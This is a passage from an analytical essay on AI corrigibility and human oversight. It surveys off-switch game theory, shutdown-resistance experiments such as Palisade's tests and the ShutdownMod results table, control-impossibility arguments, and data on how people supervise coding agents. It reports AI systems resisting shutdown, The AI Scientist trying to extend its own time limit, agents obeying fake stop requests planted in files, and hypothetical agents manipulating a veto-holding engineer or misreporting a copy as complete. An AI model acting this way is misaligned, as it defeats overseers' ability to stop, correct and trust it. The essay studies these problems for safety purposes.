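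Refusing to defer isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Their model is simpler than an overnight job because it covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the agent's only source of information about what they want. They note that an agent with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

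*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions to allow for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that an agent has less incentive to defer when it is too certain about what a person wants and considers that person irrational.

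### When the agent's picture of people is wrong

An operator's literal order may not be what the operator wants. An engineer who says "delete the old copies" presumably doesn't want to lose records that never reached the new system. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that simply follows orders.

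Milli and colleagues found that a robot performs worse when its model of a person omits something the person cares about or misjudges how rational the person is. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) identifies a more serious problem. An agent like the one in the off-switch game follows a stop command because the command is evidence about what is valuable. Programming errors can remove that reason to obey. If the programmers left "keep records that a court may need" out of the goals that the agent considers possible, and the engineer tries to stop the deletion to preserve such records, the agent can only interpret the command as a mistake. In the worked example, the agent is 100% confident, so acting is worth 10 and deferring 9.5.

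An off switch is supposed to protect against this kind of programming error, so Carey recommends looking for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, obedience might depend on one small, verified module being correct instead of on everything the agent believes about human values.

### Removing the incentive to resist

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two alternatives to uncertainty. One is to make the agent behave as if nobody will ever shut it down, so that it doesn't plan around the possibility. The other is to make it indifferent to shutdown. If finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, the designers can compensate it with 10 when someone shuts it down, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown.

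An indifferent agent also gains nothing by helping. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that it may have no incentive to maintain equipment used only for shutdown, to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid creating other agents that can't be corrected. A refinement called causal indifference gives it a reason to prepare for shutdown and avoid creating such agents, but no reason to keep the operator properly informed.

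*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer) and *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) explore a more unusual proposal, making shutdown the agent's main goal. A weak agent couldn't shut itself down, so it would do the work its designers assigned as a secondary goal. An agent strong enough to escape its restrictions would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this a less serious problem. Perez adds that the scheme protects people only if developers stop building stronger systems after such a shutdown.

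In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts that an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down when they wanted. But he argues that such an agent has proved hard to build and would be hard to verify. A shutdown button would be enough if it always worked and people always controlled it, but an agent may have a reason to interfere.

Thornley's theorems describe when an agent would interfere with its shutdown button. In Thorstad's account, the main result applies to agents whose preferences satisfy several standard conditions, such as transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The agent must also care only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause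 a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Patience makes an agent more useful on long jobs, but it can also strengthen the incentive to interfere.

Thornley's solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. The agent would prefer the better of two futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but have no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. It would do good work for as long as it ran, without trying to run longer.

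Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents could collect coins and press a button to extend the game. They learned to choose almost randomly between long and short games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time available.

Thorstad objects that this can waste a lot of value. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or ten in a long one. If it chooses at random, it collects 5.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would always collect ten. Both count as fully useful under the researchers' definition, which compares an agent only with the best possible result for the length of game it chose. In the overnight move, an agent that didn't care whether it was still running at four o'clock would be easy to stop, but the company would need another way to make sure it finished.

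A request to stop also gives the agent new information. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people should take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so it might prefer to stop even if it would otherwise have carried on. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, and overconfidence undermines it in the same way. Thorstad is mainly concerned with requests to prevent an existential catastrophe, which a caring agent would have strong reasons to heed, whereas a two-line message from a tired engineer about 12,000 records is much weaker evidence of harm.

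### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a standard called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down when the person asks. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that the person asks it to stop whenever they would expect continuing to be worse than stopping if they knew what the agent was going to do. It must also be cautious, meaning that stopping it leaves the person, on average, no worse off than an acceptable baseline.

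Together, these conditions guarantee that the person doesn't lose out on average. If carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Caution ensures that stopping is acceptable, so the overall result is also acceptable.

An agent can fail this standard without refusing an order. The engineer has no reason to stop an agent that reports "copy complete" without mentioning the 12,000 missing records, and may not dare to stop one that shuts down the old system before the new one works. Testing an agent's response to "stop" would reveal neither problem. An agent that meets the standard with one engineer may also fail it with another who reads the log less carefully.

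Carey and Everitt acknowledge that, under the guarantee, an agent could still manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to compensate. They reviewed earlier methods and found none that gives an agent an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

### Override as a cost

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that benign goals don't ensure that an agent will leave its off switch alone, though many people would expect them to. The argument applies to agents that consider their goal settled and see no value in having people check their work. If there is a 2% chance that people will stop such an agent and that it will then achieve nothing, the possibility of override reduces its expected achievement of the goal by 2%, whatever the goal is.

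A goal of making people better off rules out destroying them, but it doesn't rule out manipulating the few who can intervene. Suppose the agent's goal is the total welfare of 200,000 customers, and one of them is the engineer who can stop it. Even if manipulating the engineer destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.0005%. Removing a 2% risk of being stopped would be worth 4,000 times as much. Under Clark's simplified accounting, about 4,000 customers would have to hold a veto before the harm of manipulating them outweighed the gain.

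The calculation depends on adding up everyone's welfare and on the harm affecting only the people with a veto. An agent with an absolute rule against deceiving its operator wouldn't make that trade, and Clark notes that the argument also doesn't apply to Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences. An agent that expects the engineer to catch its mistakes would lose that benefit by manipulating the engineer, however many customers there are. Clark concedes that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in practice. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how strong the incentive would be in a real system, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

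### Agents that can no longer learn from correction

Some agents could stop responding to correction even with no incentive to resist it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider agents that modify the way they learn. Such an agent might narrow the range of concepts it can represent, give less weight to human feedback, or reject changes that would make it easier to teach. Any of these could improve its performance on its current task. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call the result structural incorrigibility, in which people keep giving feedback but it no longer changes the agent's general behaviour.

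An experiment with a small classification program illustrates the idea. One version stopped training at a fixed limit, while the other trained 2.4 times as much. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. Both then received the same corrective training, and the version that had trained longer improved about 12% less.

This is weak evidence because the average improvements were 0.0050 and 0.0044, with reported variation of more than 0.003 around each, and neither program modified itself. The experiment shows how to measure the problem, but not how likely it is in a deployed agent. The problem also matters more for agents that keep learning over weeks or months than for one whose underlying model stays fixed overnight.

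The proposed safeguard tests each change before accepting it and rejects any that makes the agent too unresponsive to corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin emphasize that the agent must not be able to rewrite this check. The agent's willingness to learn therefore still depends on a control outside it.

### Self-preservation or confusion?

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

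Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Perez reports that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

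Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined how Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in the same test. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concludes that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that it also disappeared when they told models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive.

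In contrast, Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that Palisade's models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. One reader of the DeepMind post suggested that models recognize that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but don't find this compelling enough to override explicit instructions. Another reply distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task, for which the tests provide good evidence, from a general tendency towards self-preservation, for which they provide little.

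The distinction between a confused agent and one with its own reasons to keep running matters for choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions may fix confusion, but they would be much less reliable against the second kind of agent. The distinction makes little difference to the engineer that night, since a confused agent can delete the records just as thoroughly.

### Newer tests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether agents stop in the middle of ordinary work. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing programming tasks and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six different requests at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

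The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the signature check and planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the models read. The correct response to these requests was to keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

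| Model | Ignored or refused a real request, with signature check | Ignored or refused a real request, without check | Stopped for a fake request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
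| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Training an agent to stop whenever anyone asks helps its operator stop it, but also makes the agent easier to sabotage if it can't check where a request comes from. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for its operator, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. Perez describes a deployed agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger posing as its owner.

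Verification made most models much more compliant, but models still sometimes kept working to finish a task. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models often put the task first or said that it was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was warned that the budget was running out and ordered to stop, it hurried to apply its fix first. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end. A similar rise would matter in the overnight move because the deletion is among the last steps.

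Without the signature check, the model simply carried on with its task in 77% of failures. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent to say that it is refusing, and has to look at its tool calls to know whether a stop has worked.

The low failure rates are encouraging, but the test covers only part of corrigibility. Each trial recorded a model's response to a single request, and the researchers blocked the commands the model proposed in the benchmark tasks. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, not goals the models might have acquired in training.

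Other tests have produced much higher rates. According to Faisal (2026), writing for the technology site Paktechstan, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted shutdown in 40% of relevant tests without added guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no power to change its findings. The researchers stressed that they observed this behaviour in scripted tests, not in live use. The same model's highest rate in the main ShutdownMod tests was 8.5%. Perez cites a third benchmark, built from realistic and harmless scenarios, in which the rate across models was about 16%. These differences make it unsafe to treat any one figure as a measure of a model's general tendency to resist.

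In October 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported an example from outside a test, in which an internal OpenAI model working as a research assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked for an access key it needed. After receiving the key, it completed the move to the new system by itself. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this didn't amount to misalignment, but that a model that considers and prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

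Perez concludes from the experiments, much as Sahoo does, that stopping an agent must depend on controls outside it. That is sound advice for current agents, but it doesn't resolve the original worry about an agent capable enough to defeat those controls.

An external stop adds less protection when the agent is capable of interfering with it, because the stop is then most likely to fail when the agent refuses to comply. Suppose an agent ignores 1 stop request in 100, and the external stop fails 1 time in 1,000. Both will fail together once in 100,000 attempts if the failures are independent, but more often if the agent can interfere with the external stop.

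## The view that people cannot control such agents in real time

External stops and corrections only work if somebody can tell when to use them. Some researchers doubt that anyone can once an agent is fast or capable enough, which would leave the person in the loop with a screen and a button but no effect on the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, points out that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what an agent has done or when to pause it. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* raises a similar doubt about a person who supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene while they act.

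Some people who doubt that humans can control such agents in real time conclude that the agents should be limited or forbidden. Others conclude that humans should exercise their authority before an agent starts and after it finishes. The case for each conclusion depends on whether real-time control is impossible in principle or only impractical with particular agents.

### Yampolskiy's argument

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. It distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who wants it to stop.

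| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because it judges that the passenger needs a workout |

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types of control guarantees both safety and control. Explicit control is unsafe because people give ambiguous, mistaken and malicious orders. Under delegated control, the machine makes the decisions. Implicit and aligned control give up some safety for some control, without guaranteeing either.

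One paradox is meant to show that even explicit control can't be complete. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it violates the order whether it obeys or not. This shows that no agent can carry out every order a person can phrase, but a company only needs orders like "stop deleting" to work, and these involve no contradiction.

Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks for complete certainty. He concedes that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also says that a compromise, in which people give up some capability to keep some control, could be very beneficial with limited risk. The agent moving customer records falls somewhere between the tic-tac-toe program and the superintelligence, so his argument doesn't establish how much control the company can have over it.

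### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program can contain a superintelligence. By their definition, such a program would have to block the superintelligence whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. The proof has five steps:

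1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes. If T runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful part.
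4. Ask the checker whether the new program is harmful. Its answer also reveals whether T finishes.
5. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program on any input and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Containing it would then require the impossible checker.

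The theorem is about a checker that must be right about every possible program. People can still prove things about a particular program, for example that one which prints the date and stops is harmless. A checker may also be allowed to answer "don't know." If it lets through only programs it can prove harmless, it will block every harmful program, along with some harmless ones. This doesn't meet the proof's definition of containment, which requires letting every harmless program run, but a company protecting its records may be willing to accept some unnecessary refusals.

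Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers already verify safety-critical software, such as programs for scheduling trains, but only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligence would need to be far less restricted to help with epidemics or climate change. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it, and an agent that moves customer records needs much less freedom.

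### Agents that people can check

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose building verifiable ones instead. Designers would start with components that they have proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, all with the same guarantee. Melo and colleagues also require every system to finish in a finite number of steps. Ordinary neural networks meet this requirement because each pass through a fixed number of layers takes a fixed amount of computation.

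A network that always finishes may still produce bad outputs. In principle, designers could test every input of a fixed size, but even an input of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless one.

In the overnight move, a small program could compare each old record with its new copy before letting the agent delete the original. If the copy is missing or different, the original stays. This check always finishes, and it would save the 12,000 missing records without predicting anything about the agent. It wouldn't save an original that a court needs if the copy is correct, unless somebody had included a rule to keep such originals. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining what counts as acceptable.

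Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting systems in this way leaves the problem in another form. People can in principle check a fixed system in a fixed, finite environment, though this may take far too long. But no general method can certify a system for every possible finite environment, or determine in advance whether an agent that rewrites itself will still be safe after the next change. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, use related theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

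Unpredictable behaviour is less of a problem when the agent lacks the permissions to do harm. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can avoid the result about self-modification by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, though the agent then loses some of its ability to improve itself. They can also make the agent wait after each change until a checker has approved the new version. If the agent doesn't wait, it acts for a while without approval, much as the agent in the example could delete records before the engineer understood the problem. A company could avoid this by preventing the agent from changing its own software at night.

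The theorems don't show that self-modifying agents are unsafe. As Gumbau Mezquita says, whether a particular system ever fails in this way is an empirical question.

### Reducing the number of problems

Yampolskiy also cites requisite variety, Ashby's principle that a controller needs enough different responses. In Ashby's simplest model, a given response always leads to different outcomes for different problems. With *D* kinds of problem and *R* responses,

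number of possible outcomes ≥ *D*/*R*

An engineer with 10 responses to 1,000 kinds of problem must therefore expect at least 100 different outcomes, when only one is wanted.

The engineer could learn more responses, or the company could reduce the number of problems by limiting what the agent can do. An agent that can only copy records can't delete them, email customers or change anyone's access. If this leaves 10 kinds of problem, 10 responses may be enough. Contrary to the model's assumption, a single response can also solve many problems. For example, restoring a backup reverses a mistaken deletion whatever the agent's reason for it.

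Yampolskiy also cites Roger Conant and Ashby's result that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. This seems to rule out controlling an agent that is too complex for people to understand. But the engineer can protect the records with a model of the database, which is much simpler than a model of the agent's reasoning. The protection also doesn't have to be optimal.

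The restriction leaves more work for the engineer, because an agent that can only copy records can't repair the old system if it starts failing at 3 a.m. The argument from requisite variety therefore applies more strongly to agents that need broad permissions, such as one that runs all of a company's systems.

### Authority that people cannot check

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers giving a superintelligent system a limited role in government. Governments already delegate authority to experts, such as central bankers, but elected politicians can monitor the experts' performance and take the authority back. A superintelligence might understand the politicians far better than they understand it.

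Rost evaluates the proposal with six tests: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience under stress. The proposal fails four. Better institutions might solve the problems with scope and resilience, but the failures on legitimacy and domination are harder to fix. Citizens couldn't follow the reasons for the system's decisions, which undermines its legitimacy. They also couldn't effectively contest its power over them, and on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, even a perfectly benevolent ruler dominates people who can't effectively contest its decisions.

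Safeguards that normally work independently would also fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. Suppose a company has three checks on an agent, each of which misses 10% of problems. If the checks are independent, only 1 problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all rely on a summary that the agent wrote, they may miss the same problems, and as many as 1 in 10 could get through. Adding a fourth check that relies on the summary wouldn't help, but having someone count the records directly might.

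Rost says governments should prepare for superintelligence as well as try to prevent its unsafe development, and doesn't conclude that they should ban it. But by Rost's standard, a proposal that fails any one of the six tests is inadequate. That is a reason to withhold governing authority from such a system, though it has little bearing on whether a company should let an agent copy records.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

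Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would draw the line well before superintelligence. They distinguish five levels of autonomy, which might look like this in the overnight move:

| Level | What the model decides | In the overnight move |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Drafts the email to customers |
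| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends each record for copying or for review |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter | Picks the copy command and fills in the record number |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Runs the whole move using the company's commands |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to create and run | Writes and runs its own commands |

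Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from sources including product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and considered how autonomy affects values such as accuracy and safety. They conclude that people face more risks as they give up more control. A model that chooses a single tool may choose the wrong one, while a multi-step agent's mistake can lead to further mistakes. Greater autonomy also makes agents more helpful. The paper gives reasons to expect risk to increase with autonomy, but it doesn't measure by how much.

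They recommend semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, and oppose systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints." Many agents in commercial use already write and run code, so whether this objection applies to them depends on their constraints. An agent may be within its constraints when it runs code inside a sealed copy of a database, but not when it has access to the live database.

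The levels are also an imperfect guide to danger. A multi-step agent with a delete command can destroy every customer record without writing any code, while a fully autonomous agent working on a disposable copy can't. A rule based on an agent's permissions would handle this difference better than one based only on its level of autonomy.

### Lethal decisions

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that, under current and foreseeable conditions, militaries can't justifiably use agents based on language models that combine intelligence from many sources or help manage a battle in which people may be killed. Davidovic accepts that other military uses of agents may be compatible with human control.

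Military planners want such agents for their ability to take initiative, interpret information, set their own sub-goals and remember earlier events. Davidovic argues that agents with these abilities take over the judgment that people are supposed to exercise. Suppose radar detects a vehicle moving at 45 mph and a camera detects one moving at 38 mph. An agent might conclude that both sensors are tracking the same vehicle and show the commander only one vehicle. It might also decide which sensor to trust and where to look next. By the time the commander approves an attack, the agent has already made many of the judgments that the decision depends on.

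More time wouldn't solve this problem unless the commander could also examine the original evidence. Likewise, an engineer who must approve the deletion needs a count taken directly from both databases, not just the agent's message that the copy is complete.

It is unclear how widely militaries use language-model agents for this work. Davidovic describes Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management platform that combines data from many sensors, but finds no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core. Davidovic's argument is partly about systems that militaries are expected to adopt, as the US Department of Defense said in January 2026 it intends to develop agents for battle management.

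### Bans and the Geneva agreement

Davidovic considers banning language-model agents from combining battlefield data and managing battles, but rejects the idea as unrealistic. A ban would need a boundary that someone can enforce, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it can be to agree even on a process for making rules.

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. They agreed at a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had weakened the agreement.

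Most states wanted binding rules, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reported 98 supporters midway through the conference. But decisions under the convention require consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," so a few countries can also hold up the next stage.

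Compliance with even a binding treaty would be difficult to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step. Countries that obeyed the treaty might also fear being at a disadvantage against those that didn't.

Supporters of limits can reply that they don't need a worldwide agreement to start. A company can limit its own agent by not giving it the password to the old database. A government can make similar rules for its armed forces, although outsiders may struggle to check compliance. These limits would reduce the harm from the agents they covered, though they wouldn't stop others from building dangerous ones.

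### Control before and after the action

Baum and colleagues share the doubts about real-time control but don't recommend a ban. They propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the conditions for the agent's work in advance and revises them after seeing the results.

The proposal develops Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes how a person's role changes from operating a machine to supervising it. The supervisor's five functions come from this theory. Sheridan developed it for physical systems, where it is usually clear whether the machine is doing the right thing. AI agents' work is often harder to judge, so Baum and colleagues also draw on management theory, particularly Peter Drucker's view that managers should set goals and limits for complex work and assess the results, without intervening during the work. Human employees learn what matters to an organization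 through training and conversation. Agents don't reliably learn it this way, so the person in charge has to make it explicit.

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It contains rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions (when the agent must hand a decision to a person). Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She can't check every reply, but she can tell the agent to keep unpublished work confidential and to refer certain messages to her. She later reads the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and uses them to improve the agenda.

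The agenda must include broad aims as well as immediate instructions. A self-driving car may respond correctly to traffic but ignore the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an agent may copy records exactly as instructed but fail to protect them.

This kind of oversight can fail at four points. The examples are again from the overnight move.

| Type of failure | Example |
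|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody writes down that records needed in court must stay |
| Translation | The company writes the rule, but the software applies it in only one region |
| Compliance | The rule is in place, but the agent deletes the records anyway |
| Inspection | The reviewer reads a summary that doesn't mention the deleted records |

Anticipatory oversight still allows people to intervene during a run. The escalation conditions bring a person in, and the harness can make the agent wait for an answer. The engineer no longer has to notice the problem and then stop the agent within 90 seconds.

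### What people need after delegating

Passi and Singh likewise combine steering before a run, real-time monitoring during it and an audit afterwards of what the agent did. Each has limits, and all require people to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Many products provide a way to intervene but do not meet the other three requirements.

Their research includes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists give agents ordinary research tasks and examine the results and logs. Some agents seemed to have completed a task, but closer inspection showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Someone who checked only the final result could have missed this. The primer doesn't estimate how often such errors occur.

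Passi and Singh also describe tests of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built to automate research. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to extend its own time limit instead of making them run faster. The developers had set the limit in advance, as anticipatory oversight recommends, but the system could still try to change it. Software outside the agent therefore needs to enforce the most important limits.

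More reliable agents may be harder to supervise, because people become complacent and the remaining mistakes are harder to notice. Passi and Singh recommend pauses at points where a person can inspect or redirect the work. They also want employers to give supervisors enough time, training and authority, so that supervisors don't end up taking the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

### When nobody foresaw the problem

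Rules written in advance can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. For example, a company won't write a rule to protect certain records if nobody there knows that a court needs them. Baum and colleagues would improve the agenda after each run, which suits an assistant that answers messages every day. This is less useful for moving a customer database, which the company may do only once. A rehearsal on a copy of the data could reveal some mistakes before the real move.

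Escalation conditions can also cover problems that nobody predicted in detail. The company can require the agent to stop when the two databases contain different numbers of records, even if it doesn't know why records might go missing. An instruction to ask for help when uncertain is less reliable. At 2:00 a.m. the agent is confident that the copy is complete, so it has no reason to ask, but comparing the totals would still make it stop.

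Broader conditions catch more unexpected problems but produce more questions for the engineer. Suppose each question takes 220 seconds to answer, as in the earlier example. If 2% of the agent's 1,200 tool calls lead to a question, the engineer spends 88 minutes answering. If 20% do, the answers take 14 hours and 40 minutes, which is longer than the night. The company would have to hire more engineers, accept a slower move or let the agent make more decisions alone.

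## Can a person keep up with the agent?

An engineer who answers an agent's questions for hours will make mistakes, and so will one who watches a screen where almost nothing goes wrong. Supporters of all three views can accept this, but they disagree about the cause. If the job is badly designed, engineers can redesign it, but if human attention has a fixed limit, the company needs safeguards that work when nobody notices a problem. Those who rely on corrigibility would have the agent notice some of the problems itself and stop to ask.

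### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data come from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops.

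Anthropic's explanation is that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to continue, so they may have differed from other users at the start.

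People supervised agents less on more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After the agent had finished, they pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, which is about ten times as often. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, so an engineer who needs 60 seconds to notice a problem would usually notice it after the turn had ended.

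Objecting afterwards works well for code that isn't in use yet, but it would work badly for the overnight move, because the agent may have deleted the old customer records by the end of the turn.

Frequent objections don't guarantee careful review either. Developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. Yet code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 detectable security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but one likely explanation is that people object to failures they can see, such as a broken page, and miss flaws that leave the program working.

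The agents did little to make up for this. They asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted them. In Anthropic's own data, however, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people stopped it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters, which may account for some of the difference.

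### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace most requests for approval, partly because users approved 97% of requests. Anthropic's case for the change needs careful reading because the company sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer.

People who approve nearly every request may still be paying attention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched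 off.

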